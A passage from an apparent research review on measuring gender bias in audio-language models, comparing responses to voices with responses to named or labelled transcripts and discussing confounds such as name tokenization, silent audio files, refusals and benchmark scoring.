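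Tokenization is a less obvious difference. A language model's tokenizer may keep Emily as one token but split Emilee into two, so the model has to assemble the name from its parts. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, examined 12 tokenizers. Among 7,469 relatively common names, at least one tokenizer had a single token for 49.8 percent of the male names and 25.7 percent of the female ones. After adjustment for frequency and length, the odds of having a single token were still 3.36 times as high for male names. The share of names with a single token was 47.2 percent for those associated with White Americans and 17.6 percent for those associated with Black Americans.

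To test whether the number of tokens in a name affects a model's processing, Nayeem and Rafiei formed 200 pairs of names, one a single token and the other split into two or three. The names in each pair matched in gender, ethnicity, frequency and length. They measured how strongly each name brought up favourable words such as "excellent", rather than unfavourable ones such as "lacking", in the middle layers of three models. In a hiring task, the average score was 0.072 higher for single-token names, on a scale where each word had a weight between −5 and 5.

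The models would not necessarily have recommended those people more often, because the difference in the hiring task had reversed by the time the model produced its output. The differences also varied by model, ranging across the four tasks from 0.154 to 0.366 for Qwen and from 0.002 to 0.026 for Llama. Bhetwal and colleagues could not observe how often each name occurred in the training data, so tokenisation may not be the cause. They saw little sign that token count contributed to bias in their models' choices, although they note that An and Rudinger found in 2023 that it contributed to name bias in an older generation of models. The evidence that tokenisation changes answers is therefore weaker than the evidence for age and popularity. Tokenisation is probably a minor issue in the main experiment, since most of the top 50 names are common enough to have their own token.

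The effect of a name also depends on the task. On the logic questions in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed by an average of only 0.6 percentage points between men's and women's names. A name probably affects the result less when a question has one right answer than when it asks about a stranger's job.

### What a name gap looks like in hiring

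Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, found a gender gap that came from names alone. They asked 13 language models whether to invite an applicant to a phone screening, using about 6,000 real American job postings. Each model judged 48,048 pairs of applicants with the same education and work history, one with a man's name and one with a woman's. The names in each pair were either both distinctively Black or both distinctively White.

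GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, accepted only the man in 1,750 pairs and only the woman in 827. Its gap was (1,750 − 827) / 48,048, or 1.92 percentage points in favour of men. Ten of the 12 newer models favoured women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points (the highest was Claude 3 Haiku). GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no clear gap. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash linked names with stereotyped jobs in the main experiment, so a model that treats names equally in one task may not do so in another.

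The same study shows why the male and female names have to match in ethnicity. Llama 3.1 8B accepted applicants with Black names 3.01 points more often than those with White names, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted those with White names 2.12 points more often. These differences are similar in size to the gender gaps. If the female names suggested a different ethnicity from the male names, the comparison could produce a gender gap in a model that has none, or hide a real one.

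### How a weak cue shrinks the gap

Suppose that a model answers "lawyer" 60 percent of the time when it takes the speaker for a man and 50 percent when it takes the speaker for a woman. Its true gender gap is 10 points. Now suppose it reads each name as the intended gender only 90 percent of the time, and as the other gender in the remaining 10 percent:

men's names: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 50 = 59 percent

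women's names: 0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 51 percent

The measured gap is 8 points, although the model's bias hasn't changed. If the voice made the speaker's gender completely clear, the same model would have a 10-point gap in audio, and the experiment would show a 2-point amplification that came only from the names.

The general formula is

measured gap = true gap × (accuracy for men's names + accuracy for women's names − 1)

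If the model correctly infers gender from 75 percent of men's names and 75 percent of women's, the measured gap will be half the true gap, and if it can only guess, the measured gap will be zero. Accuracy can also differ by gender. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), LLaMA-3-8B inferred users' gender from their names with 88 percent accuracy overall, but did better for men than for women. If accuracy were 95 percent for men's names and 80 percent for women's, a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 7.5.

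The formula assumes that the model treats every name as either male or female. If it instead treats the unclear 10 percent of names as neutral and answers "lawyer" for them 55 percent of the time, the measured gap in the first example is 9 points.

Misread names alone are unlikely to explain the largest result in the main experiment. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 99 percent of speakers' genders correctly from their voices, and its gap on professions was about 16 points in audio and 6 in text. If it were equally biased in both, it would have to infer the wrong gender from nearly a third of the names to produce the smaller gap in text, which is implausible for names such as James, Mary and Jennifer.

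Even a name that the model associates with women, such as Jennifer, can be a weak cue, because it appears only once, at the start of a line, whereas the voice is present throughout the recording. A smaller gender gap with text than with audio can therefore result from the weaker cue, and does not necessarily mean that the model is less biased when processing text.

Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models from 2023 and 2024, which are now old, what salary to offer an applicant. They marked gender either with a typically male or female name or with a neutral name followed by pronouns such as "(she/her)". In LLaMA 2 7B and Mistral, the difference between the salaries suggested for men and women was about twice as large with pronouns as with gendered names. This may be because pronouns mark gender more clearly, or because adding them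 draws attention to gender or suggests something else about the applicant. Stating the speaker's gender outright instead of using a name raises the same difficulty.

### Selecting and testing names

A researcher should first test each candidate name on the model under study. In a fresh conversation, the researcher should present the name in the same format as the experiment, such as "Emily says:" followed by a bland sentence, and ask whether the speaker is a man or a woman, with "cannot tell" as a third option. Repeating this with several sentences gives an accuracy for each name, and the averages for men's and women's names can go into the formula above. If the model refuses to guess, the researcher can have it continue a sentence about the person and count the pronouns it uses, as Cai and colleagues did.

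Asking about age, ethnicity and nationality in the same way is also useful, since a model may not infer these as the researcher intended. Keita and colleagues tested this with résumés that signalled ethnicity through names, affiliations and, for some groups, languages. Four models identified the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions correctly at least 98.5 percent of the time. They identified the White versions as White only 8 percent of the time, and otherwise mostly answered that they couldn't tell.

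The next step is to match the names. Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues did this for Japanese résumés in *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). They chose names whose final sound and final written character strongly indicate gender, excluded any name whose pronunciation is shared by men's and women's names, and formed 12 pairs matched by frequency rank. Every applicant had the surname Sato, the most common in Japan. Five models scored applicants with women's names an average of 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale.

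Men's and women's names were hard to match on length, because Japanese women's names tend to be shorter, so Hoffstedde and colleagues included length in their statistical model instead. This is reasonable, but length is a sign of gender in Japanese, so adjusting for it could remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Reporting the result with and without the adjustment would show how much the adjustment changes it.

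For English recordings, names should fit the speakers' ages and countries as well as match each other. The Speech Accent Archive gives each speaker's age, so a researcher can choose a man's and a woman's name that were about equally common in the decade when the pair were born. British speakers should have names that are common in Britain. Adding "Mr" or "Ms" makes the gender clearer. Keita and colleagues added these titles to their résumés, but they also used "Mrs", which shows that a woman is married.

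The number of names limits how precise the result can be. Suppose that individual names raise or lower the share of "lawyer" answers for reasons unrelated to gender, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. With n male and n female names, the standard error that this adds to the gender gap is

5 × √(2/n)

That is 5 points with two names of each gender, 2 points with 12, and 1 point with 50. Making more recordings with the same names doesn't help. Keita and colleagues used between 670 and 1,452 different full names for each combination of gender and ethnicity, and no name appeared on more than 12 résumés.

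The analysis should treat the names as a random sample from all the names the researcher could have used. Hoffstedde and colleagues gave each name pair its own term, called a random effect, in their statistical model. Answers that share a name are not independent, just as answers that share a speaker are not. Each name should also appear with many texts, and each text with many names, so that the effects of name and text can be separated.

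The results should include a separate figure for each name, along with the name's accuracy in the first test and the approximate age of people who have it. Readers can then see whether a few names produce most of the gap. If the gap disappears without Betty, Dorothy and Shirley, the model was probably responding to age.

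## Silent audio and other differences between the two conditions

Even with well-chosen names, a comparison between voice and text can go wrong if the two conditions differ in some other way, as they did for one model in the main experiment. GPT-4o Audio received a silent audio file with each named transcript, while the other three models in the comparison received only text. Holtermann and colleagues don't report how long the file was. GPT-4o Audio was also the only model whose answers about professions were more stereotyped with names than with voices.

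The researchers could perhaps have avoided the silent file by requesting a spoken answer in every condition and analysing only the text that came with it. Microsoft's *Quickstart* for the same model on Azure lists text alone as a valid input when the output includes speech.

### How silence changes answers

A silent file is still input to an audio-language model, because the encoder turns silence into vectors too. In *When Silence Matters*, Li, Lin and Lee (2025) tested whether silence and other irrelevant audio change the answers to written questions. They used six open models and three text benchmarks: GSM8K (arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects). Each model answered the questions from the text alone, then with five seconds of silence, five seconds of synthetic noise, or a real recording such as music or rain.

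Accuracy can hide the effect, because an answer that changes from right to wrong cancels out one that changes from wrong to right. Li and colleagues therefore also report the influence rate, which counts both kinds of change:

influence rate = (right answers that became wrong + wrong answers that became right) / number of questions

The table gives their results for silence in two models, in percent.

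| Model | Benchmark | Accuracy, text only | Accuracy with silence | Influence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | GSM8K | 79.2 | 79.2 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | ARC-Challenge | 77.8 | 77.7 | 9.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | GSM8K | 81.2 | 80.2 | 13.0 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | ARC-Challenge | 78.8 | 76.3 | 15.7 |

About one in ten of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's answers on GSM8K changed, but its accuracy stayed the same, so about 5 percent of the answers must have become wrong and another 5 percent right. For Phi-4-multimodal on ARC-Challenge, about 9 percent became wrong and 7 percent right.

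The effect grew as Li and colleagues lengthened the silence from 1 to 30 seconds and as they raised the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. Larger models changed their answers less often than smaller ones of the same design. On GSM8K, switching from silence to noise changed the correctness of 5.7 percent of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's answers, about half as many as switching from no audio to silence did. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from having any audio input, rather than from the kind of sound.

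*Selective Listening* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2026) followed this up with everyday sounds and unrelated speech instead of silence. With everyday sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's accuracy on MMLU rose from 67.4 to 67.6 percent, but 817 answers became wrong, 840 became right and 598 changed from one wrong option to another. The influence rate leaves out the last group, so Sun and colleagues added a measure, answer flip, that counts every change of answer. Of these measures, only answer flip would work in a gender test like the main experiment, because its questions have no right answers.

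Sun and colleagues also tried to reduce the disturbance by weakening the output of one late layer in each model's audio encoder whenever the instruction did not ask the model to listen. This lowered the influence rate by up to 34.1 percent. They compared this method with removing the audio in only one model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, and removing the audio worked better. On ARC-Challenge, that model's influence rate was 8.2 percent with everyday sounds, 6.1 percent with the layer weakened and 2.9 percent with the sound removed.

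That last figure should have been close to zero, since the comparison was with the same model answering the same questions from text alone. Some answers apparently change between runs for reasons unrelated to sound, such as small differences in how the software builds the prompt. Li and colleagues don't report how often answers changed between two text-only runs, so their influence rates may include some of these unrelated changes.

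### Can silence explain the reversal?

If silence made GPT-4o Audio change some of its answers at random, its gender gap in text would shrink. Take a model that answers "lawyer" for 60 percent of men's names and 40 percent of women's, and let a random tenth of all its answers switch to the other term:

men's names: 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 40 = 58 percent

women's names: 0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 42 percent

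The gap falls from 20 points to 16, and the log odds ratio from 0.81 to 0.65. Random switching shrinks the gap, as misread names do, so it can't produce the large text result for GPT-4o Audio. If switching occurred, the model's true bias in text and the reversal were both larger than the published figures.

Silent audio could explain the reversal only if it made answers more stereotyped. To account for the whole difference between text and voice on professions, it would need to add about four stereotyped choices per hundred. If it changed 10 percent of the answers, as in some of Li and colleagues' tests, about seven of every ten changes would need to be towards the stereotype. That is possible, but there is no evidence for it in the benchmark results, and Li and colleagues tested no commercial models.

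The wording of the question is one reason to expect a lopsided effect. The researchers asked which term best described "the person speaking". A model that receives an audio file may link this phrase to a voice in the audio. If the file is silent, the phrase can refer only to the person named in the transcript, so the model might give the name more weight than it would with text alone. If this explanation is right, GPT-4o Audio's gap in text would be smaller without the silent file, and the other three models' gaps would grow if they received one.

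The adjective results give little support to the idea that silence makes the model focus more on the name. GPT-4o Audio received the same kind of silent file with those questions, but its text result was close to zero, showing no clear stereotyping. The adjective results don't rule the idea out, though, because the model may associate names more strongly with jobs than with personality traits, as Gemini 2.5 Pro also did in text.

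### The safeguard against judging people by their voices

Alternatively, the text result may be ordinary and the voice result unusually low. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for "ungrounded inference", which means inferring things about a speaker that the audio alone can't establish. Its examples include occupation, personality traits and gender identity. The main experiment asked about occupations and personality traits, so its questions fit this category almost exactly. A name in a transcript might not trigger the same refusals, because the rule concerns inferences from audio.

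The safeguard clearly affected direct questions about gender. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that an October 2024 version refused nearly every request to identify a speaker's gender or age. Holtermann and colleagues, who probably used a later version, excluded GPT-4o Audio from their gender detection results because it consistently declined to answer.

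But GPT-4o Audio seems to have answered nearly all the questions about professions. The published confidence intervals would be wider if many answers were missing. Their widths give a rough estimate of at least 47,000 usable answers out of 49,320 for voices and at least 43,000 for names, unless the program that extracted the answers counted some of them twice. If the safeguard caused the low voice result, it probably changed the model's choices rather than making it refuse to answer. For example, training a model not to judge people by their voices might teach it to choose between "lawyer" and "legal assistant" without using the voice.

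Another kind of training could have the same effect. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4o on a diverse set of voices so that the model would behave the same whoever was speaking. It then tested the model with 27 English voices from many countries and three of the company's preset voices, and found no variation across these voices in when the model followed or refused requests. The tests did not measure gender stereotypes.

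Neither kind of training stopped the speaker's voice from affecting GPT-4o's answers. He and colleagues had their synthetic voices say "I consider myself a great construction worker" and asked the model whether to promote the speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65 percent) and eight of the 23 female ones (34.8 percent). With so few voices, the difference could be partly due to chance, and some variations of the test showed less bias or none. Still, the result suggests that the voice can influence a decision when the question does not ask the model to describe the speaker. This fits a safeguard triggered by particular kinds of questions better than it fits training that made the model treat all voices alike.

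The safeguard is a more plausible explanation for the reversal than silence, because it is a known feature of GPT-4o and covers the questions in the experiment. But the evidence for it is indirect. Holtermann and colleagues don't report testing GPT-4o Audio without the silent file or the other models with one, so their results can't separate the two explanations, and both could be partly right.

Researchers can no longer settle the question by repeating the experiment on the same model through the standard service. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 7 May 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4o-audio-preview, the model that Holtermann and colleagues used. The same page lists gpt-4o-audio as available until January 2027, but in *The model gpt-4o-audio does not exist*, a post on OpenAI's forum, the developer priyata.kaneria reported that requests for it fail. OpenAI recommends gpt-audio-1.5 as a replacement.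 Testing that model would be useful in itself, but it may have been trained differently, so the test could not show why the older model gave the result it did.

### Refusals, wording and transcription errors

Refusals can distort a comparison even when they are less frequent than in Lin and colleagues' gender task. Consider a model that would answer "lawyer" for 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, but refuses to give a third of its stereotyped answers when it hears a voice:

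| Speakers | "Lawyer" | "Legal assistant" | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 men | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 100 women | 40 | 40 | 20 |

The gender gap is zero among the answers that remain after refusals. If the model doesn't refuse when it reads a name, the gap in text is 20 points, and the experiment shows a reversal. The table shows that equal refusal rates for men and women don't prevent this distortion, because it depends on which answers the model withholds.

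Researchers should publish the number of refusals for each gender, condition and term pair. Holtermann and colleagues report refusals in the gender detection task but not in the choice between terms. In their separate analysis by pitch, the intervals for GPT-4o Audio on adjectives are consistent with only about 2,300 answers per group of clips, compared with about 6,000 for the other models. Refusals are one possible reason for the difference.

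Lin and colleagues counted refusals by searching for words such as "sorry" and by asking another language model to judge each response. The model wrongly classified many transcriptions as refusals. The word search missed refusals in a singing task, where GPT-4o sometimes wrote out the lyrics instead of rating the performance. A researcher should check a sample of responses by hand before relying on either method.

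The wording of the request can also change the refusal rate. Two of the tasks used by Lin and colleagues asked whether two recordings came from the same speaker, and GPT-4o tended to refuse one task and answer the other. Lin and colleagues suspect the instructions caused this, although the recordings also differed. Separate results for each of the three wordings in the main experiment would show whether the reversal depends on one of them.

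The same wording can also mean different things in the two conditions. A recording may sound like a message from the user, in which case "the speaker" is the user. In "Emily says: I missed football practice", the speaker is someone the user is quoting. A model might describe its user more cautiously than it describes Emily. Introducing the recording as a clip of another person would make the conditions more alike.

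The model also has to recognise the words in a recording, while the transcript is already correct. Sun and colleagues had four models transcribe 400 clips of read English and measured the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The rate ranged from 2.45 percent for Phi-4-multimodal to 60.82 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. Failure to recognise words may not account for all of these errors. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B had an error rate of 21 percent in one test but transcribed 55 percent of the clips perfectly, so some of the errors may come from a small number of responses that went badly wrong.

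Errors in recognizing words mostly contribute to the medium effect if they are equally common and similar for men and women. They matter more if the model mishears one gender more often, because it then responds to different words for men and women. This is unlikely to have much effect when the question is unrelated to what the speaker says, as in the main experiment, but it could have a large effect when the model has to assess an interview answer or a description of symptoms. To check, a researcher can ask the model to transcribe every clip, compare the error rates for men and women, and repeat the text condition with the model's own transcripts instead of the correct ones.

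### When text and audio conflict

Some experiments give a model text and speech together, for example by attaching a name to a recording. The model may then give more weight to the text. In *Who Wins the Conflict?*, Cho, Yoo and colleagues (2026) gave two open models a text and a recording that contradicted each other, such as a text about closed stations and a recording about open ones. They then asked a question with two possible answers, one matching each. A model with no preference would choose each answer half the time.

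When the recording came before the text, Qwen2-Audio followed the text in 70 or 71 percent of cases, depending on which version of the sentence was in the text. When the text came first, it did so in 47 to 50 percent of cases. Ultravox followed the text in 56 to 66 percent of cases, whichever came first. The order of the inputs can therefore affect the result, at least in Qwen2-Audio, which is also one of the models in the main experiment.

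The model retains information from the recording even when the text conflicts with it. On questions where the sentences differed by an adjective, Qwen2-Audio's answers matched the recording 33 percent of the time. This rose to 82 percent when Cho and colleagues disabled the parts of the network most important for processing the text.

In the main experiment, no written name competed with a voice, so this preference for text can't explain the voice results. The closest case was GPT-4o Audio's text condition, where a line of text described someone speaking but the audio contained no speech. A model that favors text would treat Emily as the speaker, as the researchers intended. The preference would make results harder to interpret in a test that paired a man's name with a woman's recording. Even if the answers followed the name, the voice might still have a strong effect when no name is present.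 However, Cho and colleagues studied contradictory facts rather than gender cues, so the preference could be stronger or weaker in such a test.

### Controls

The simplest control is to run the text condition with and without a silent file on every model that accepts both. If the gender gap stays the same, silence is not a problem for that model, even if many individual answers change. If the gap changes, the version with silence is the closer match for the voice condition because both include audio, while the version without it shows how the model treats ordinary text. The researcher should report both versions, and should also run one of them twice to measure how often answers change when the input is identical.

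The silence should last as long as the recording it replaces, because longer silence has a larger effect. Clips in the main experiment averaged about 12 seconds, so a fixed five-second file would not match most of them. The file format and the order of text and audio should also match those in the voice condition.

Li and colleagues reduced the effect of irrelevant audio by generating eight answers to each question and taking the most common one. For Qwen2.5-Omni-3B on GSM8K with silence, this lowered the influence rate from 10.2 to 4.3 percent. Telling the models to focus on useful information did not work reliably. But majority voting is unsuitable for measuring bias because it exaggerates small preferences. If a model answers "lawyer" 55 percent of the time for men and 45 percent for women, taking the majority of nine answers changes these figures to about 62 and 38 percent, widening the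 gap from 10 points to 24. Averaging the nine answers makes the estimate more stable without widening the gap.

A stricter control replaces the silence with one voice reading every named transcript aloud, including the name, so "Emily says" and "Jake says" come from the same speaker. The model then processes speech in both conditions, and the difference is whether the gender cue comes from the speaker's voice or from the name. With a model like GPT-4o Audio, this would also help test the safeguard. If the gap remained large when the names were spoken, audio input alone would not be what suppressed it in the voice condition.

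Ideally, the model would classify the reading voice as male about as often as female. If no such voice is available, one man and one woman can each read all the transcripts, and the researcher can average the results. The question should ask about "the person quoted" rather than "the person speaking", which could now mean the reader. The voice condition must use the same phrase and introduce each recording as a quotation.

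## Adding an unnamed transcript and a stated gender

Even when the recordings and named transcripts are made more alike, neither shows what the model would answer if nothing indicated the speaker's gender.

Suppose a model answers "lawyer" for 60 percent of transcripts with men's names and 50 percent of those with women's names. The 10-point gap doesn't show which names cause it, but unnamed transcripts can. If the model answers "lawyer" for 60 percent of unnamed transcripts, it treats an unidentified speaker like a man, and only the women's names change its answers. If the figure is 50 percent, only the men's names do. If it is 70 percent, both kinds of name lower the share, perhaps because any name makes the speaker seem like a character in a story.

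A baseline is even more important when the words themselves lean towards one gender. If a model gives a stereotypically feminine answer to 55 percent of women's recordings and to 55 percent of the bare transcripts, the women's voices did not change the rate. Without the transcript result, the model might seem to be stereotyping women.

### Four versions of each item

BASIS-Bench, the set of tests that Ambilduke and colleagues published in October 2026, includes this baseline. Each model receives every item in four versions:

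| | Gender not stated | Gender stated |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | The voice is the main cue | Voice and label |
| Transcript | No cue except the wording | Label only |

The stated gender is an extra line in the prompt that describes the speaker as male or female. The prompt contains no instruction to use this information.

Comparing the recording with the unnamed transcript gives the total effect of hearing the speech, which combines the medium effect with any response to the speaker's gender. Adding a gender label to the transcript shows how the model treats men and women when the speaker's gender is unambiguous. Adding the label to the recording helps explain a small gap in the voice condition. If the gap grows, the model has stereotypes that the voice alone did not bring out.

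The gender gap for unnamed transcripts should be zero because the wording is the same for both groups. A gap of zero is a check that the experiment works, but it isn't evidence that the model is fair.

### The continuation task

The stereotype test in BASIS-Bench uses an older dataset, which Lin, Chen and Lee introduced in *Spoken Stereoset* (2024). They rewrote items from two text datasets in the first person with the help of GPT-4o. A synthetic voice reads a short opening, such as "We were seated at the bar", and the model chooses one of three continuations. One, in which the group orders whiskey and talks politics, counts as stereotypical for a male voice. Another, in which they order Cosmopolitans and talk fashion, counts as stereotypical for a female voice. The third is an irrelevant sentence about a cotton backpack. At least five American annotators judged each item, and the researchers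 dropped items on which fewer than half agreed.

The four models in the 2024 study, which are now old, chose the stereotypical continuation over the anti-stereotypical one between 48.7 and 52.3 percent of the time. With transcripts, the range was 49.6 to 50.9 percent. Lin, Chen and Lee concluded that the models had minimal gender bias, and that text models are fair on these items when they have no information about the speaker.

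The transcript scores don't support that conclusion, because the researchers combined the results for men and women. The fashion continuation is stereotypical for her and anti-stereotypical for him. If each text has as many male as female voices, a model that chose fashion every time would still score 50. For recordings, the combined score does contain some information:

combined score = 50 + gender gap / 2

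Qwen-Audio-Chat's score of 52.3 therefore corresponds to a gap of about 4.6 points. The transcript scores should all have been exactly 50, but they were off by up to 0.9 because the models chose their answers with some randomness. An error of that size changes the gap by almost 2 points, so the smaller differences between models mean little. Lin, Chen and Lee warned that a low score doesn't necessarily mean less bias, and suspected that the models made little use of speakers' voices because they were trained mainly on tasks such as transcription.

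Ambilduke and colleagues reviewed the 489 gender items by hand and kept 242. They removed items that mixed gender with age, such as one that begins "I am 80 years old", and items with an implausible alternative, such as a speaker who describes herself as very kind and then as a violent kickboxer. They also removed items that don't work when the gender is swapped, such as wearing a dress to a company gala, which may be stereotypical for a woman but isn't an equally plausible choice for a man. All the reviewers co-wrote the paper, so they may share assumptions about what counts as a stereotype.

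The researchers averaged the results over all six orders of the three options to cancel out any preference for a letter or position. They tested eight open models: Audio Flamingo 3, Audio Flamingo Next, DeSTA2.5, MOSS-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, Step-Audio2 and Voxtral.

### What the gender results show

The paper reports stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices for each model. Calculating a gender gap from these figures requires counting the same continuation for both groups. The feminine continuation is the stereotypical choice for a woman and the anti-stereotypical choice for a man. The table below gives averages over the eight models, in percent. These averages and gaps are calculated from the published percentages, and the paper does not report them.

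| Condition | Women, stereotypical (feminine) | Men, stereotypical (masculine) | Men, feminine | Gap in feminine choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed transcript | 54.8 | 43.3 | 55.1 | −0.2 |
| Recording | 56.9 | 41.9 | 54.9 | 2.1 |
| Recording and stated gender | 61.6 | 45.4 | 52.2 | 9.4 |
| Transcript and stated gender | 66.0 | 49.2 | 49.5 | 16.4 |

The last column is the share for women minus the share for men, before rounding.

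This calculation works only if the male and female voices read the same texts, and the paper's appendix indicates that they do. The 242 texts have 1,434 recordings, or about six each. Since the gender part of Spoken StereoSet has only six voices, three male and three female, nearly every text must have been recorded by both. The transcript results confirm this, because for every model the share of feminine choices differed by no more than 0.5 points between transcripts of the women's recordings and transcripts of the men's, as expected when the text is identical.

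With the unnamed transcript, the models had no information about gender beyond the wording. They preferred the feminine continuation about 55 percent of the time, whoever the speaker was, which is why they seem to stereotype women (54.8 percent) more than men (43.3 percent).

Recordings raised the share of stereotypically feminine choices for women by 2.1 points and lowered the share of stereotypically masculine choices for men by 1.4 points. Feminine choices for men also fell, by 0.2 points, so the recordings did not simply push everyone towards feminine continuations. Most of the lost masculine choices became irrelevant or unusable answers, mainly in DeSTA2.5 and Audio Flamingo 3. When those answers are excluded, the share of feminine choices rises by 2.8 points for women and 0.7 points for men. The shift common to both is therefore less than a point, and the remaining increase of about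 2 points for women is a gender gap.

That gap may not be reliable, because three voices of each gender are very few. If the share of feminine choices varied between voices of the same gender with a standard deviation of only 2 points, the formula used for names would give a standard error of 1.6 points for a model's gap. Averaging over eight models may not help much, because they all heard the same six voices. By contrast, the gap from the stated gender is large, and it doesn't depend on the voices when the model reads a transcript.

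The models also differ widely, as their gaps in feminine choices show:

| Model | Recording | Recording and stated gender | Transcript and stated gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 5.3 |
| Audio Flamingo Next | 1.0 | 11.6 | 11.1 |
| DeSTA2.5 | 3.8 | 8.3 | 16.8 |
| MOSS-Audio | 6.7 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | −0.3 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0.2 | 12.4 | 28.0 |
| Step-Audio2 | 2.7 | 9.3 | 23.4 |
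| Voxtral | −0.1 | 11.9 | 23.8 |

MOSS-Audio is the only model with a substantial gap from the voice alone. Both Qwen models and Voxtral have almost none, although all three have large gaps when the prompt states the speaker's gender.

The baseline also shows which label has more influence. In the text condition, describing the speaker as female raised the share of feminine continuations by 11 points, and describing the speaker as male lowered it by 5.5. Comparing only the two labels would show the 16-point gap, but not that two thirds of it came from the female label.

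The paper's main measure, the ICAT score, can hide these effects. With these data, the score is almost exactly twice the smaller of the stereotypical and anti-stereotypical percentages, so 100 means an even split. A model that prefers feminine continuations for everyone loses points even if it treats men and women identically. Qwen3-Omni scored 73 for women's recordings and 74 for men's, although its gender gap was only 0.2 points. When the prompt stated the speaker's gender, the gap grew to 12.4 points, yet the average score improved from about 74 to 76. The male label moved men's results closer to an even split, and the resulting rise in their score outweighed the decline in women's. Ambilduke and colleagues note this problem and attribute it to averaging the two scores.

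### Why the main experiment found more bias in voice

In the main experiment, most of the models compared were more biased with voices than with named transcripts. In BASIS-Bench, all eight models had a smaller gap with a voice than with a transcript and a stated gender. Much of this apparent contradiction comes from the text condition.

On the log odds scale, the average results from BASIS-Bench are 0.08 for recordings and 0.69 for transcripts with a stated gender. Holtermann and colleagues tested eight models with voices, and the mean was 0.10 for adjectives and 0.20 for professions. Their results for named transcripts ranged from 0.03 to 0.40. The tasks and models differ, so these numbers are only roughly comparable, but the voice results are much closer to each other than the text results are.

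The choice of text version can reverse the conclusion within one study. In BASIS-Bench, the gap for recordings is 2.3 points larger than the gap for unnamed transcripts, but 14.4 points smaller than the gap for transcripts with a stated gender. Unnamed transcripts are suited to testing what happens when someone who normally types starts speaking, since people rarely state their gender in a typed request. Adding a stated gender helps test whether a voice has as much influence as an explicit label.

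A name is likely to fall in between. Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, asked five open text models to write self-descriptions for people of different genders and ethnicities. They introduced each person with a title and surname, such as "Ms. Garcia", or with an explicit description, such as "a Hispanic woman". They counted the words that were significantly more common for a group than for a reference group of men or White people. Names led to fewer of these words in all five models. "Ms." leaves little doubt about gender, so the models probably didn't just miss the cue. But the prompts also varied ethnicity, which a surname indicates less clearly.

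*Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) found an even larger difference. In a test about one type of ADHD, 93 percent of the responses were associated with women when the gender cues were explicit, and 61 percent when they were implicit. The 61 percent figure closely matched the researchers' clinical comparison data. One explanation they suggest is that explicit cues trigger measures against bias, which then overcorrect. If so, a gap produced by a stated gender does not always come from stereotypes in the training text.

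Other evidence on labels and names is less consistent. In *It's How You Ask* (2026), signing a request with a man's or a woman's name had virtually no effect on the answers, which fits the idea that names can be weak cues. However, *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) reports that explicit gender cues changed the feedback on essays in only a few models, though strongly in those. None of these studies used recordings. Adding named transcripts to BASIS-Bench would directly test how much of the 16-point gap remains when "Emily says" replaces the label.

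The wording of the question may explain why some voice results were larger in the main experiment than in BASIS-Bench. The question in the main experiment was about "the person speaking", which directs attention to the speaker. In BASIS-Bench, the model has to choose an appropriate continuation, which it can do from the words alone.

Another part of BASIS-Bench suggests that this matters. Ambilduke and colleagues told the same eight models to adapt their answers to the speaker's voice when choosing between options for a man and a woman, such as a men's or women's watch. The models chose the woman's version for 76 percent of women's recordings and 61 percent of men's, a gap of about 16 points. Qwen3-Omni's gap was 22 points, compared with 0.2 in the continuation task. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the options in this task also mention gender openly. A cleaner test would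 keep the continuation task and change only the question, for example to "Which continuation would this speaker be more likely to say?"

The difference in voices is a less convincing explanation. BASIS-Bench uses only synthetic voices for this test, while most clips in the main experiment are of real people. But several models identified the gender of the synthetic voices almost perfectly, so the voices aren't ambiguous. Clip length could matter more. The gender clips in the original Spoken StereoSet average 3.4 seconds, against about 12 seconds in the main experiment, so they give a model less of the voice to respond to. Holtermann and colleagues report only combined figures for the main experiment. Separate results for its Spoken StereoSet clips would help show whether the source of the recordings matters.

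Differences between models could also account for much of the disagreement. Voxtral is the only model in both studies, and its voice bias was close to zero in both. Holtermann and colleagues compared voice with text for four models, but Voxtral was not one of them, so no model has contradictory results for that comparison. BASIS-Bench did not test Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the largest voice bias in the main experiment, or any other closed model.

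The best-supported explanation for the different text results is the use of labels rather than names. The wording of the question is a plausible explanation for the different voice results. To confirm either explanation, someone would need to run both tasks on the same models.

### Does the bias come from the language model?

Ambilduke and colleagues conclude that the models largely inherit their stereotypes from the underlying language model. They point out that recordings and transcripts give similar results when the prompt is otherwise the same. For unnamed transcripts, this is weak evidence, because a preference for feminine continuations that applies to everyone is not a stereotype about women. The stated gender provides better evidence, because a 16-point gap without any sound must come from how the model processes text.

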